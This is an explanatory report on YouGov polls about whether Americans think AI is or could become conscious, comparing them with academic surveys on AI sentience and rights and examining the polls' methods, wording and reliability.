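# YouGov polling of Americans on whether AI is or could become conscious

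## What has YouGov asked Americans about conscious AI, and what did they answer?

YouGov is a polling company that runs online surveys of people who have signed up to take them. Since at least 2023 it has regularly asked Americans about artificial intelligence, mostly about jobs, trust, regulation and everyday use. On two known occasions, in April 2025 and spring 2026, it also asked whether AI could become conscious.

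On April 30, 2025, YouGov asked 3,516 US adults, "How likely do you think it is that some artificial intelligence (AI) systems will ..." YouGov's *How likely do you think it is that some artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025) gives the result as a row of six percentages: 10, 17, 28, 12, 8 and 25%. These most likely mean that 10% thought some AI systems were already conscious, 45% expected some to become conscious, 20% did not, and 25% were not sure.

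This was a daily question, a single question that YouGov puts to several thousand panel members and publishes on a separate page. In its longer AI surveys, YouGov puts a series of questions on the same theme to about 1,100 adult citizens. It then publishes a topline, which is a table of the overall percentages for each question, and breakdowns by age, sex, party and other characteristics.

YouGov's question, as published, does not define consciousness. In philosophy the word usually means having subjective experience, as a dog presumably does when it smells its dinner and a toaster does not. Sentience is the narrower capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and suffering, although some surveys use the word loosely to mean consciousness. Moral consideration means counting a being's interests for their own sake when deciding how to act, such as by not kicking a dog because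 it would hurt the dog, rather than only because its owner is watching. It need not include legal rights. A person could think an AI system is conscious without having decided whether it can suffer or what anyone would owe it.

### Working out the labels

The 2025 page gives six figures without the answers they belong to. The best guide to those answers is YouGov's *AI* (2026), a survey of 1,099 adult citizens between March 31 and April 2, 2026. *AI* repeats the question word for word and lists the options as "They already have", "Definitely will happen", "Probably will happen", "Probably won't happen", "Definitely won't happen" and "Not sure". Applying these labels to the 2025 figures is an inference, because YouGov might have changed the options in between, or the 2025 page might list them in a different order.

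The order, at least, looks reliable, because we can check it against another question. In YouGov's *Do you think you could ever form a deep emotional bond* (2025), a daily question about AI chatbot companions that went to 5,484 adults, the unlabelled figures are 1, 3, 8, 18, 61 and 9%. YouGov asked the same thing six months later in *AI Usage* (2026) and got 1, 2, 8, 18, 59 and 12%, this time with labels running from "I already have" down to "Definitely not" and then "Not sure". The two sets are so close that the daily page almost certainly listed its results in the order of the printed answers.

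The other plausible set of labels comes from YouGov's question on whether AI will become more intelligent than people, which offers the answers "It already is", "Very likely", "Somewhat likely", "Not very likely", "Not likely at all" and "Not sure". If the 2025 consciousness question used a similar scale, the totals would not change, since both scales start with "already", followed by two answers leaning towards yes, two leaning towards no, and "not sure". Either way, 55% said that AI was already conscious or would be, which is 73% of those with a view (55 of 75). The labels matter only for finer distinctions, such as whether the 17% thought conscious AI was certain or just very likely.

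### The same question a year later

| Answer | April 30, 2025 (labels inferred) | March 31–April 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| They already have | 10% | 7% |
| Definitely will happen | 17% | 9% |
| Probably will happen | 28% | 24% |
| Probably won't happen | 12% | 19% |
| Definitely won't happen | 8% | 14% |
| Not sure | 25% | 27% |

Americans were much more doubtful the second time. The share saying "already" or "will happen" fell from 55% to 40% (from 73% to 55% among people with a view), and the share saying it won't happen rose from 20% to 33%. The share who were unsure barely changed. Sampling error alone wouldn't normally produce a fifteen-point drop, but one survey was a short daily poll of adults and the other was a long survey of adult citizens, so some of the change may come from the method rather than from people changing their minds.

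No breakdown of the 2025 answers by age, sex or party was found. In the 2026 tables, the share who said that AI was already conscious or would become so barely differed by party (41% of Democrats, 39% of independents and 42% of Republicans). Men said so slightly more often than women (43% against 38%), mainly because more women were unsure. People aged 65 and over were the least likely to say so, at 33%, compared with 40% to 44% in the three younger groups. College graduates and people without a degree were equally likely to say so (40%), but 9% of those without a degree thought some AI was already conscious, compared with 4% of graduates. Graduates were also more likely to say that AI would not become conscious (37% against 30%). These groups are small (209 people were 65 or over, and 282 were under 30), so gaps of a few points mean little.

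### Legal rights, and whether anyone could tell

In the 2026 survey, YouGov also asked whether AI systems should have "any legal rights or protections" if they become conscious. Only 14% said yes, while 55% said no and 30% were not sure. Someone who wanted nothing more than a ban on cruelty to conscious machines could have answered yes. Because the question was conditional, people who think AI will never become conscious could still say what should follow if it did.

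Age made more difference to support for rights than to expectations of conscious AI. Support was 23% among people under 30, 20% among those aged 30 to 44, 10% among those aged 45 to 64, and 7% among those 65 and over. The 45-to-64 group was about as likely as the under-30s to expect conscious AI, but less than half as willing to give it any legal protection. Rights were opposed by 62% of Republicans and 47% of Democrats. Democrats were only slightly more likely to support them, at 15% against 12%, and far more Democrats than Republicans were undecided.

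Opposing legal rights for conscious AI doesn't rule out giving it moral consideration, which YouGov does not appear to have asked Americans about directly. It asked a closer question in Britain, reported in *How much responsibility do we have to treat human-like AI well*, where 53% said that people have a "great deal" or a "fair amount" of responsibility to treat an AI well if it can think and learn like a human being. Only 15% of Britons expected people to treat an AI well if it could think or feel like a human, and 50% expected them to treat it poorly. The 53% can't be compared directly with the American 14%, because the British question was about a duty rather than a law, and an AI that thinks like a person is not necessarily conscious. Still, the British result leaves open the possibility that many Americans who reject legal rights for conscious AI would accept some duty towards it.

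YouGov then asked whether humans would be able to know that AI systems were conscious, if they ever were. 31% thought it would be possible, 23% thought it impossible, and 46% were not sure, the largest undecided share of the three questions. Among those under 30, 44% thought humans could know, compared with 27% of those aged 45 and over. Someone who believes that nobody could ever tell would have trouble justifying an answer of "They already have" or "Definitely won't happen" to the forecast question. YouGov's tables don't cross the two questions, so they don't show how many people combined these answers.

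### How consciousness compares with intelligence

YouGov has asked more often whether AI will eventually become more intelligent than people. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from March, 14% said it already was and 44% called it likely. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey from March 5–7, 13% said it already was, 47% called it likely, 24% called it unlikely and 17% were unsure. In YouGov's spring 2026 polling, 10% said it already was, 44% called it likely, 27% called it unlikely and 19% were unsure.

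In spring 2025, Americans gave similar answers about AI's intelligence and its consciousness. About 60% said AI was or would be more intelligent than people, and about eight weeks later 55% of a different sample said it was or would be conscious. The 2026 survey allows a better comparison because the same people answered both questions, about a minute apart. The gap was wider in that survey, at 54% for superior intelligence and 40% for consciousness, and more people were unsure about consciousness (27% against 19%). Some of that gap could come from the answer scales, because "somewhat likely" is easier to choose than "probably will happen".

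It makes sense that the answers differ, because intelligence and consciousness are different things. Intelligence is what a system can do, such as solving problems, learning or planning, and other people can test it from the outside. Consciousness is whether the system experiences anything while doing it. Few people suppose that a chess program enjoys winning, even though it can beat every human player, while nearly everyone thinks a newborn baby feels pain, though it can do very little. Someone might argue that enough intelligence of the right kind brings consciousness with it, but this doesn't follow from the meaning of the words alone.

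Respondents in 2026 seem to have distinguished AI's abilities from consciousness. Asked how AI compares now with people who do a job professionally, 47% rated it better at translating languages and 34% better at creating software, but just 7% thought any AI system was conscious. The same distinction matters when interpreting newer polls. In November 2026, YouGov's *Do you think AI will be able to solve math problems* (2026) asked Americans about AI outdoing the best human mathematicians, and a "yes" to that question expresses a view only about AI's ability.

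### The record so far

The April 2025 question may have been YouGov's first on conscious AI, but YouGov doesn't publish every question it asks. Each of its longer surveys ends with a count of "questions not reported", and those questions may or may not have been about AI.

| Survey | Published question on consciousness, or on rights for conscious AI | Questions not reported |
|---|---|---|
| June 1–5, 2023 | None | 45 |
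| August 14–20, 2023 | None | 62 |
| March 14–18, 2024 | None | 62 |
| March 5–7, 2025 | None | 103 |
| April 23–25, 2025 | None | 85 |
| April 30, 2025 (daily question) | Likelihood of consciousness | – |
| August 8–11, 2025 | None | 63 |
| March 31–April 2, 2026 | Likelihood of consciousness, legal rights, whether humans could know | 55 |
| April 1–5, 2026 | None | 58 |

Because so many questions are unpublished, a blank in the middle column shows only that YouGov reported nothing on the subject. Still, it is a little surprising that YouGov's *AI Uses* (2025), which went to 1,100 citizens a week before the daily question, has no published item on consciousness or even on superior intelligence. YouGov's August survey, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), has no published item on either subject.

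The list has gaps. YouGov's *Views on AI* is the topline of one of the two 2023 surveys above, but no topline has been found for an AI survey from April 2023. It is also unclear whether YouGov asked about consciousness in two later surveys. *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024) surveyed 1,145 citizens on March 18–21, and *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), conducted on August 14–16, opens with a question about the most likely causes of human extinction. The daily questions are even harder to account for because YouGov publishes so many, and its archive from 2022 onwards could contain an earlier one about consciousness.

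YouGov published three AI questions on April 30, 2025. YouGov's *Do you think people should be polite to AI chatbots* (2025) asked the same 3,516 adults whether people should say "please" and "thank you" to chatbots. They split 46%, 26% and 28%, presumably for yes, no and not sure. People can be polite to a chatbot out of habit, without thinking that it has feelings. The wording and results of the remaining question have not been found, though its page (YouGov, 2025) links to the other two.

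A longer-running YouGov series, *Robot intelligence*, might also be relevant. Twice a year, YouGov asks between 1,001 and 1,085 US adults which of several statements they most agree with. Neither the statements nor the results have been found, so it is unknown whether any of the statements mentions consciousness or feelings.

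## How far can the YouGov figures be trusted?

### The order of the answers

The 55% for April 2025 is right only if "already" came first in YouGov's list of answers. YouGov put it first in March 2024 and again in spring 2026, but not on April 3, 2023. That day, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults whether AI would become more intelligent than people and published the figures 27, 30, 14, 9, 6 and 15%, again without labels. AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), which the research group has since updated, gives the same poll as 6% "already", 57% likely and 23% not likely. Those totals match YouGov's figures only if "already" came fifth, just before "not sure".

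If the consciousness question used that older order, 8% thought AI was already conscious, 27% expected it to become so, and 40% did not. The total for "already" or "will happen" would then be 35% instead of 55%, and it would not have fallen in 2026, when it was 40%. The newer order is still more likely, because YouGov had adopted it for the intelligence question a year earlier. But the 2026 survey is safer to rely on because its labels are printed.

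### How YouGov makes its longer surveys

Anyone can join YouGov's panel and earn points worth a little money by answering surveys, so this "opt-in panel" is not a cross-section of the country. YouGov (2026) describes how the company corrects for this, and YouGov (2024) gives the details for the survey of March 14–18, 2024:

1. YouGov takes a random sample of people from the American Community Survey, a large government survey. It samples separately within groups defined by gender, age, race, education, region and voter registration, so that each group has the right size. It doesn't interview these people. It only uses their characteristics.
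2. For each of them, YouGov looks for the most similar panel member. It measures how far apart the two people are on each trait, gives more importance to some traits than others, and adds up the distances. This is called sample matching.
3. YouGov then weights the answers, counting some people more than others to correct the imbalances that remain. In March 2024 it weighted by gender, age, race, education, voter registration, whether and how people voted in 2020, and which party they had identified with before November 2022. The heaviest respondent counted about 6.5 times as much as the average one, and the lightest about a twentieth as much.

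This works only if panel members and other people with the same traits would, on average, give the same answers. YouGov considers that plausible in most cases, but it is less obvious for questions about AI. Two 60-year-old women in Texas might match on education, race and voting record, but the one who fills in surveys on her phone for points may well have spent more time with chatbots. None of the traits in the March 2024 survey measures familiarity with technology, and YouGov notes that it couldn't match on computer use because everyone on the panel has used a computer.

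Polling online may distort the figures only slightly. When Rethink Priorities, a research organization, weighted its April 2023 online poll on AI by how often respondents used the internet, the results hardly changed. But that poll also couldn't reach people who never go online.

### How the daily questions differ

YouGov asks its daily questions in sets of three, according to its *Methodology* (now three or four, according to its *Daily results*). Visitors to the website can also answer and see a live, unweighted count, but YouGov excludes their votes from the final results. It weights the remaining responses by age, gender, race, education and political party.

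YouGov weights its daily questions by fewer variables than its longer surveys, leaving out region, voter registration, turnout and past vote. Its account of the daily questions doesn't mention sample matching. In a 2016 YouGov article, its chief scientist, Douglas Rivers, argued that most surveys need to weight by more than demographics, because people who take surveys tend to be unusually interested in politics. The missing political variables may not matter much for questions about AI consciousness, since Democrats and Republicans gave almost the same answers in 2026. An unusual interest in technology would matter more, and neither method corrects for that.

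### The margin of error

A margin of error gives the range within which chance alone would normally move a percentage, usually at 95% confidence. For a result of 50%, it is about

0.98 × √((1 + s²) / n)

where n is the number of respondents and s is the standard deviation of the weights, which have a mean of one. More respondents make the margin smaller, and more uneven weights make it larger.

In March 2024, n was 1,073 and s was 0.855, so the formula gives 3.9 points, the margin YouGov published. It also gives the published 4 points for a later YouGov survey with 1,131 respondents and more uneven weights (s = 0.951). Weighting considerably reduced the precision of the March 2024 survey, to about what 620 equally weighted people would have given.

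YouGov (2025) gives no margin of error for the April 2025 question. With 3,516 respondents and equal weights, it would be 1.7 points. If the weights varied as much as in March 2024, it would be 2.2 points, but YouGov hasn't published the weights, so this second figure is only an illustration. For an answer that 10% of people chose, the margin would be smaller, about 1 to 1.3 points.

Under the same assumption about weights, chance would normally account for a difference of up to about 4.5 points between the 2025 and 2026 surveys, given their sizes. The fifteen-point drop is much too large to be chance, if the labels are right. The drop from 10% to 7% in the share answering "already" is just outside the range expected from chance for such small percentages, but the unrounded drop could fall within it.

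### False answers

YouGov points out that the margin of error doesn't cover errors from question wording, differences between people who take surveys and people who don't, or untruthful answers. Untruthful answers are a particular problem for opt-in panels, because some people rush through surveys to collect the reward.

This happened to YouGov in December 2023, when a poll it ran with *The Economist* found that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that "the Holocaust is a myth". Pew Research Center repeated the question word for word with a panel recruited at random by mail, and 3% agreed (*Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results*, 2024). In Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024), Rivers, speaking for YouGov, said that the survey team had relaxed its quality checks for people under 30 to get enough of them, and should have excluded about half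 of that group. He said that YouGov had since tightened its rules, and that it uses around 100 indicators to spot unreliable respondents.

*No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) is the newest large test, and used 11,114 adults from a different supplier, the Lucid marketplace. Of these, 10% claimed to have visited the International Space Station, and 18% failed at least one of four such trap questions. Inattentive people also tend to pick answers near the top of a list. Across 13 questions, moving an answer to the top raised its share by an average of 7 points, and by 11 points among people under 30. Removing those who failed the trap questions cut the average effect from 7 points to 3. YouGov screens its own panel, so its polls are probably less affected.

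"They already have" is the first answer on YouGov's printed list for the consciousness question. YouGov often randomizes the order of answers, but it is unclear whether it did so here. On the intelligence question, 6% chose "already" in April 2023, when it was listed fifth, and 14% did in March 2024, when it was listed first. AI improved a lot in between, so the order may explain only part of the rise.

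A few false answers can greatly distort a small percentage. Undark cites an earlier Pew study that classed 4% to 7% of respondents in opt-in polls as bogus. If 5% of YouGov's sample were bogus and all of them chose the first answer, the poll would show 10% saying that AI was already conscious when only about 5% of genuine respondents thought so. The same bogus respondents would raise the total for "already" or "will happen" only from 53% to 55%. This is close to a worst case, since some bogus respondents would choose other answers, but it shows why the risk of bogus answers should reduce confidence in the 10% much more than in the 55%.

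The breakdowns by age need similar caution. Bogus respondents disproportionately claim to be young, and they tend to answer "yes". Some of the age gap in support for legal rights in 2026 could therefore come from inattentive respondents who falsely claimed to be young. Courtney Kennedy, Pew Research Center's head of survey methods, similarly said in the center's May 2026 interview *Q&A* that opt-in polls can do about as well as random ones at measuring what all adults think, but have produced errors for young adults and for rare behaviors and beliefs.

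### YouGov's record

Opt-in samples are less accurate than random ones on average. Pew Research Center (2023) compared several of each with government statistics on 28 subjects, such as health and work, and found that the opt-in samples' average error was twice as large. But accuracy varies a lot between companies. *Assessing the accuracy of online nonprobability surveys*, an earlier Pew study, tested nine opt-in samples and found an average error of 5.8 points for the best and 7.2 for the runner-up. Pew called the best one "sample I", and Rivers later revealed that it was YouGov's. It was also more accurate than Pew's own randomly recruited panel.

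Elections provide a more recent test. Stevenson (2026), in *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath*, compared five pollsters' final surveys with the November results in close Senate races. YouGov came third. It missed the winner's lead by an average of 3.98 points in five races, while the two best pollsters missed by 2.10 and 2.42 points in six. All five of YouGov's misses understated the Democrat, by as much as 8.1 points in Texas. Errors in the same direction suggest a biased sample or a late swing more than chance. Answers about AI consciousness can't be checked against a vote, so a bias of that size in them could go unnoticed.

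### What the question invites people to say

Even a perfect sample would leave some doubt about what people meant by "conscious". Two people might agree about everything that AI can do and still give different answers because they define the word differently. One who takes it to mean "able to describe what it is doing" could reasonably answer that some chatbots already are conscious, while one who takes it to mean having feelings could answer "probably won't happen".

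The rest of the wording makes it easy to say yes. A single conscious system would satisfy "some". "Eventually" has no end date, so people who expect conscious AI next year and people who expect it in the year 3000 could both say yes. Polls on human extinction give an idea of how much a date can matter. In an undated YouGov question from 2023, 44% thought it very or somewhat likely that AI would cause human extinction. When Rethink Priorities asked about specific periods, 9% thought it at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% within 50 years. The answer scales differed too, so the dates may not account for the whole gap.

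The "not sure" option has the opposite effect, because it lowers every other share by giving people without an opinion an answer to choose. In 2025, with the newer order of labels, the 55% who expected conscious AI would remain a majority even if everyone who was unsure had answered "no". The 2026 result is less secure, because a survey that forced everyone to choose could find anything from 40% to 67% expecting conscious AI. Leaving out the unsure, as in the 73% and 55% given earlier, assumes that they would split like everyone else.

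### A test of YouGov's wording

Nobody appears to have repeated the consciousness question with different wording, but in April 2023 Rethink Priorities did so with two of YouGov's other AI questions. One was about an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing some AI systems. YouGov (2023) had told people that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter, without mentioning anyone who disagreed, and 69% supported a pause. About a week later, YouGov tried three versions of the question, one of which included an opposing view, and support was between 58% and 61%. When Rethink Priorities told 2,444 adults that some technology leaders supported a pause and others did not, 51% supported it and 25% opposed it.

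The more balanced wording may have lowered support, as Rethink Priorities suggests, but it probably isn't the whole explanation, since YouGov's version with an opposing view still got 60% support. In the Rethink Priorities survey, 20% were neutral, an option that YouGov's original question doesn't seem to have offered. Without that option, some of them might have chosen "somewhat support". Rethink Priorities also recruited its respondents through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, then modeled how their answers varied with traits such as age, income, party and state to estimate what the whole population would say. A different panel and adjustment could easily change a result by several points.

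Support in YouGov's own polling fell by at least eight points between a daily question to 20,810 adults and a survey of 1,000 citizens a week later, even though one version of the later question also mentioned the thousand signatures. Each version probably went to only about 330 people, giving a margin of error of around seven points, so chance could explain much of the fall. But the method changed in a similar way between the 2025 and 2026 consciousness questions, and the result moved in the same direction.

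The other question was whether AI would eventually become more intelligent than people. Rethink Priorities kept YouGov's wording but changed the answer options. In its survey, 10% said AI already was, 15% called it extremely likely, 19% highly likely, 22% moderately likely, 15% only slightly likely, and 15% not at all likely. Counting "moderately likely" as a yes gives about 67%, close to YouGov's 63%, while counting only "highly likely" and above gives 44%. Either total is defensible, because YouGov's "somewhat likely" has no exact equivalent on the other scale. The share who ruled it out was also higher, at 15% against YouGov's 9%. This may be because 15% of YouGov's respondents chose "not sure", or because Prolific's users are more skeptical than YouGov's.

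## What do researchers' own surveys find, and do they cite YouGov?

Researchers have asked Americans about conscious AI in much more detail than YouGov has. The Sentience Institute, a research organization, began its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey in 2021. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports on three waves totaling 3,500 US adults. The main survey had 1,232 respondents in November and December 2021 and 1,169 in April and May 2023. A supplement with different questions had 1,099 respondents between May and July 2023. Respondents came from Ipsos iSay, Dynata, Disqo and other commercial panels. The 2023 answers date from the first months after ChatGPT became popular. The researchers planned further waves, so newer AIMS figures may exist.

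*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola et al., 2025) reports a May 2024 survey that asked the US public and AI researchers the same questions. The final public sample was 825 adults recruited through Prolific. The 582 researchers responded to an email sent to people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal in 2022. Only 6.2% of those who received the email took part. It mentioned AI but not consciousness, so people with strong views about consciousness had no special reason to reply.

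An earlier survey asked only about the law. In *Protecting sentient artificial intelligence*, Martínez and Winter (2021) asked 1,061 US adults, also from Prolific, what legal status an AI should have if it could feel pleasure and pain.

Unlike YouGov, all three teams defined their key terms for respondents. The AIMS researchers defined sentience as "the capacity to have positive and negative experiences, such as happiness and suffering". Dreksler and colleagues asked about "subjective experience", which they defined as the ability to experience the world from a single point of view, including perceiving and feeling. Their survey therefore covered consciousness in general, while the other two covered sentience.

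The table separates three questions: whether any AI is conscious now, whether any will be, and what people would owe it.

| Question | Survey, date and sample | Wording | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | YouGov, April 2025 (3,516 adults) and spring 2026 (1,099 citizens), own panel | How likely some AI systems are to "eventually develop consciousness" | "They already have": 10% (label inferred), then 7% |
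| Now | Anthis and colleagues, spring 2023, 1,169 adults, several panels | Whether "any robots/AIs that currently exist" are sentient | 19% yes |
| Now | Dreksler and colleagues, May 2024, 368 adults, Prolific | Chance that an AI with subjective experience existed in 2024 | Median 5% |
| Future | YouGov, spring 2026, as above | As above | 33% definitely or probably will happen |
| Future | Anthis and colleagues, spring 2023, as above | Whether AI could ever be sentient | 38% yes |
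| Future | Dreksler and colleagues, May 2024, as above | Chance that one will exist by 2100 | Median 60% |
| Owed | YouGov, spring 2026, as above | "Any legal rights or protections" if AI becomes conscious | 14% yes |
| Owed | Anthis and colleagues, spring 2023, as above | "I support granting legal rights to sentient robots/AIs" | 38% of those with an opinion agreed |
| Owed | Dreksler and colleagues, May 2024, 341 adults, Prolific | "Protection under the law from harm and mistreatment" | 48% agreed |
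| Owed | Martínez and Winter, published 2021, 1,061 adults, Prolific | "The right to bring a lawsuit in at least some possible cases" | 35% in favor |

### Is any AI conscious now?

In the main 2023 wave of AIMS, 18.8% said that some existing AIs were sentient, 42.2% said that none were, and 39.0% were not sure. Among people aged 18 to 35, 25.6% said that some were, compared with 10.7% of those aged 55 and over. Asked in the same wave when AI would become sentient, 20.0% said that it already was. The supplement also included the question "Do you think ChatGPT is sentient?", but Anthis and colleagues don't report the result in the text of their paper.

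The 20% from 2023 and YouGov's 10% from 2025 came from different kinds of questions, so the gap doesn't show that belief in conscious AI halved. The AIMS researchers asked directly about the present and offered only "yes", "no" and "not sure". YouGov asked about the future, and "They already have" was one of six possible answers. A person who half suspects that chatbots feel something might answer "yes" in the first survey and "Probably will happen" in the second.

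The definitions differed too. The AIMS researchers told people that "robots/AIs" included "virtual copies of human brains" and machines that might exist only in the future, which may have made sentience seem more plausible. Their definition of sentience probably had the opposite effect, because it emphasized pleasure and pain, which Dreksler and colleagues warn may make people more skeptical. AIMS still found more believers than YouGov did. The surveys also used different panels, so there is no way to tell how much of the gap reflects a change of opinion.

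Neither series, taken alone, fell by half. Answers to the AIMS question did not change significantly between 2021 and 2023, even though ChatGPT came out in between. YouGov's figure fell only from 10% to 7%.

Dreksler and colleagues asked each person for a probability, and the 5% in the table is the public's median answer, not the share of Americans who thought AI was conscious. At least a quarter of the public put the chance at zero, and at least a quarter put it at 25% or more, which pulled the average up to 16%. The AI researchers were more doubtful, with a median of 1% and an average of 12%.

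The AIMS answers also support the distinction between ability and experience in YouGov's 2026 survey. On a scale from 0 to 100, people in 2023 rated existing AIs at 67 for thinking analytically but only 37 for experiencing emotions. The first rating had risen by about four points since 2021, and the second by about two and a half. For large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, the ratings were 58 and 33.

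*Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023) examined which of these ratings tended to go together. People who rated language models as friendlier also tended to rate them as more rational. Ratings for feelings and emotions formed a separate group, so people can find a language model friendly without thinking that it feels anything.

### Will any AI be conscious?

The best-known AIMS forecast, made in 2023, is that sentient AI would arrive within five years, or by 2028. The researchers asked people to guess how many years it would take AI to become sentient. Respondents could enter a number, say AI was already sentient, or say it never would be, which 10% did. They could not say they were unsure.

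The researchers also asked the same people whether AI could ever be sentient, this time offering "not sure" as an answer. 38% said yes, 24% said no and 38% were unsure. About 90% had given a number of years or said "already" when asked about timing, so roughly half of the sample must have done so without saying that sentient AI was possible. The median also leaves out everyone who answered "never", so it summarizes people's guesses about timing and is a poor guide to how many Americans expected sentient AI at all.

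It is also unclear whether the forecast got shorter. *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2023) gives a median of ten years for 2021, but the introduction of the later paper by Anthis and colleagues gives five. Between the two waves, the researchers also changed how people entered "already" and "never", and they advise caution about the comparison.

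Dreksler and colleagues asked for forecasts in two ways. They gave some people a date and asked for the chance that an AI with subjective experience would exist by then. The medians were:

| | 2024 | 2034 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 1% | 25% | 70% |
| US public | 5% | 30% | 60% |

They gave the other respondents a probability and asked for the year. The median year for a 50% chance was 2050 among both the public and the AI researchers, more than twenty years later than the AIMS forecast. That may be too early, because respondents couldn't answer "never" in this version. In a separate question, the public gave a median 25% chance that AI would never have subjective experience, compared with 10% among the AI researchers.

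The two surveys gave fairly similar results when they used similar formats. AIMS respondents put the chance of sentient AI within a century at 64% on average, and Dreksler's public sample put the chance of AI having subjective experience by 2100 at 58%. The difference between 2028 and 2050 therefore looks more like an effect of the question than a disagreement between the two samples.

The AI researchers' overall forecasts did not differ significantly from the public's, so people don't expect conscious AI just because they know little about the technology. But building AI doesn't necessarily make someone an expert on consciousness. Philosophers were more divided in a 2020 survey that Dreksler and colleagues describe. It found that 39% accepted or leaned towards the view that future AI systems could be conscious, and 27% rejected or leaned against it. For current systems, 82% rejected or leaned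 against the view that they are conscious, and 3% accepted or leaned towards it.

### What would people owe a conscious AI?

In the main 2023 wave of AIMS, 71% agreed that "sentient robots/AIs deserve to be treated with respect", 58% supported welfare standards for them, and 38% supported legal rights. In the supplement, a different sample saw the same statements without the word "sentient", and agreement was lower, at 56%, 43% and 27%. Mentioning sentience therefore made a difference, but more than half of those who agreed with each statement about sentient AI might have agreed without that word.

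Dreksler and colleagues asked whether society should protect the welfare of various groups "for their own sake", which comes closest to asking about moral consideration. Among the public, 43% agreed that society should protect the welfare of AI with subjective experience, and 32% disagreed. Agreement was 22% for AI without subjective experience, 49% for businesses and 91% for animals. The AI researchers gave similar answers, with 46% in favor of protecting AI with subjective experience and 30% against.

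Martínez and Winter also found that sentient AI ranked low. On a scale from 0 to 100, people rated the legal protection it should have at 50, compared with 73 for animals and 48 for corporations. They rated the protection it then had at 24. A third said that at least some sentient AIs should count as persons under the law, a smaller share than for any of the other eight groups in the survey.

All of these results are much more favorable to AI than YouGov's 14%. Part of the gap arises because the AIMS percentages leave out people who had no opinion. If YouGov's did the same, its figure would be 20%. That is still only about half of the 38% in AIMS, even though YouGov's "any legal rights or protections" should have been easier to accept than "legal rights".

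The answer options probably explain some of the remaining difference. People in AIMS and Dreksler's survey could "somewhat agree", while YouGov's respondents had to choose between yes, no and not sure. The AIMS respondents had also read that sentient AIs could suffer, and Dreksler's had to suppose they were confident that the AI had subjective experience. Opinion may also have hardened in the two or three years before YouGov asked, but these surveys can't show whether it did.

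Support also depended on what the AI would get. In Dreksler's survey, 55% of the public agreed that people should care for and protect an AI with subjective experience as they do their pets, while 48% supported legal protection from harm, 36% some civil and political rights, and 33% freedom from the control of others. Support was higher for giving the AI duties, with 77% saying it should be accountable for its actions and 85% saying it should have a responsibility to treat all other beings well.

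Few people required certainty that an AI had subjective experience before giving it any moral consideration. The median requirement was 67% confidence among the public and 65% among researchers. The public's figure is far above the 5% chance that the typical member of the public gave to any such AI existing in 2024, and slightly above the 60% they gave for 2100. However, the requirement applies to a particular AI, while the 5% and 60% are estimates of whether any such AI would exist.

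### Why might people want both respect and a ban?

Many of the Americans who thought that sentient AI would deserve respect also wanted to ban its development. Support for "a global ban on the development of sentience in robots/AIs" was 58% in 2021, 61.5% in the main 2023 wave and 69.5% in the supplement. The 69.5% comes from different people than the 71% who wanted respect for sentient AI, but the main 2023 wave included both questions. If the same people had opinions on both, at least 32% of them agreed with both.

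The two views are compatible, because one is about how to treat a sentient AI and the other is about whether to create one. Someone can oppose breeding dogs with faces so flat that they struggle to breathe because they care about dogs. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has similarly argued for a moratorium on artificial consciousness because it could lead to a great deal of suffering.

Others may want a ban to protect people. The AIMS evidence suggests this motive is more common, although the researchers didn't ask for reasons. In the supplement, Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis found that people who were more in favor of bans tended to be less concerned about how AIs are treated. Their measure combined the ban on sentient AI with bans on AI-enhanced humans and robot-human hybrids, which were both slightly more popular. Fear would explain support for all three bans, while a wish to protect AIs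 from suffering would not obviously explain support for banning AI-enhanced humans. In the main 2023 wave, 75% thought AI might harm future generations, and in Dreksler's survey 59% of the public thought AI with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without it.

In their report on the main 2023 wave, Pauketat and colleagues worry that drawing attention to AI's dangers could make people care less about AI welfare. That is possible, but a correlation can't show which attitude affects the other, or whether something else, such as general distrust of technology, affects both.

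The majority for a ban may also depend on the wording. When Dreksler and colleagues asked whether governments should ban AI with subjective experience, 31% of the public agreed and 41% disagreed. Unlike the AIMS question, theirs offered a neutral answer, but even excluding people who were neutral or didn't know, support would be 43%, well below the AIMS figures. The supplement's higher figure may partly reflect its other questions, which dealt more with risks to humans.

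### Do these researchers cite YouGov?

None of these works appears to cite YouGov's consciousness question, and most came out too early to do so. Anthis and colleagues presented their paper at a conference that opened four days before YouGov asked the question on April 30, 2025, and the other AIMS reports and the survey by Martínez and Winter are older. AI Impacts' catalogue of US polls, last updated in January 2024, lists several YouGov polls on AI, but its YouGov entries up to August 2023 contain no result on consciousness.

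Dreksler and colleagues rely mainly on AIMS and a 2023 US poll by Public First, a research company, for the claim that most people don't think current AI is conscious but don't rule it out for the future. They don't cite YouGov's question, though they could have, since their paper refers to articles from as late as October 2025. YouGov's results would have supported the same claim. Other papers and posts on AI welfare may cite those results.

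The AIMS researchers do cite YouGov on other subjects. Anthis and colleagues cite two daily questions from April 3, 2023, in which 46% were concerned about AI causing human extinction and 69% supported a six-month pause in some AI development. The date and both figures match the entry in the AI Impacts catalogue. Anthis and colleagues also cite a YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, in which 82% wanted AI development to go "slowly and deliberately".

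The AIMS supplement repeated both daily questions with YouGov's wording but used other companies' panels. Concern about extinction was 51.5%, about five points higher than in YouGov's poll, and support for a pause was 69.1%, almost the same as in YouGov's. Rethink Priorities had found only 51% support for a pause with a more balanced wording, and the AIMS result makes it less likely that YouGov's panel was the main reason for that gap.
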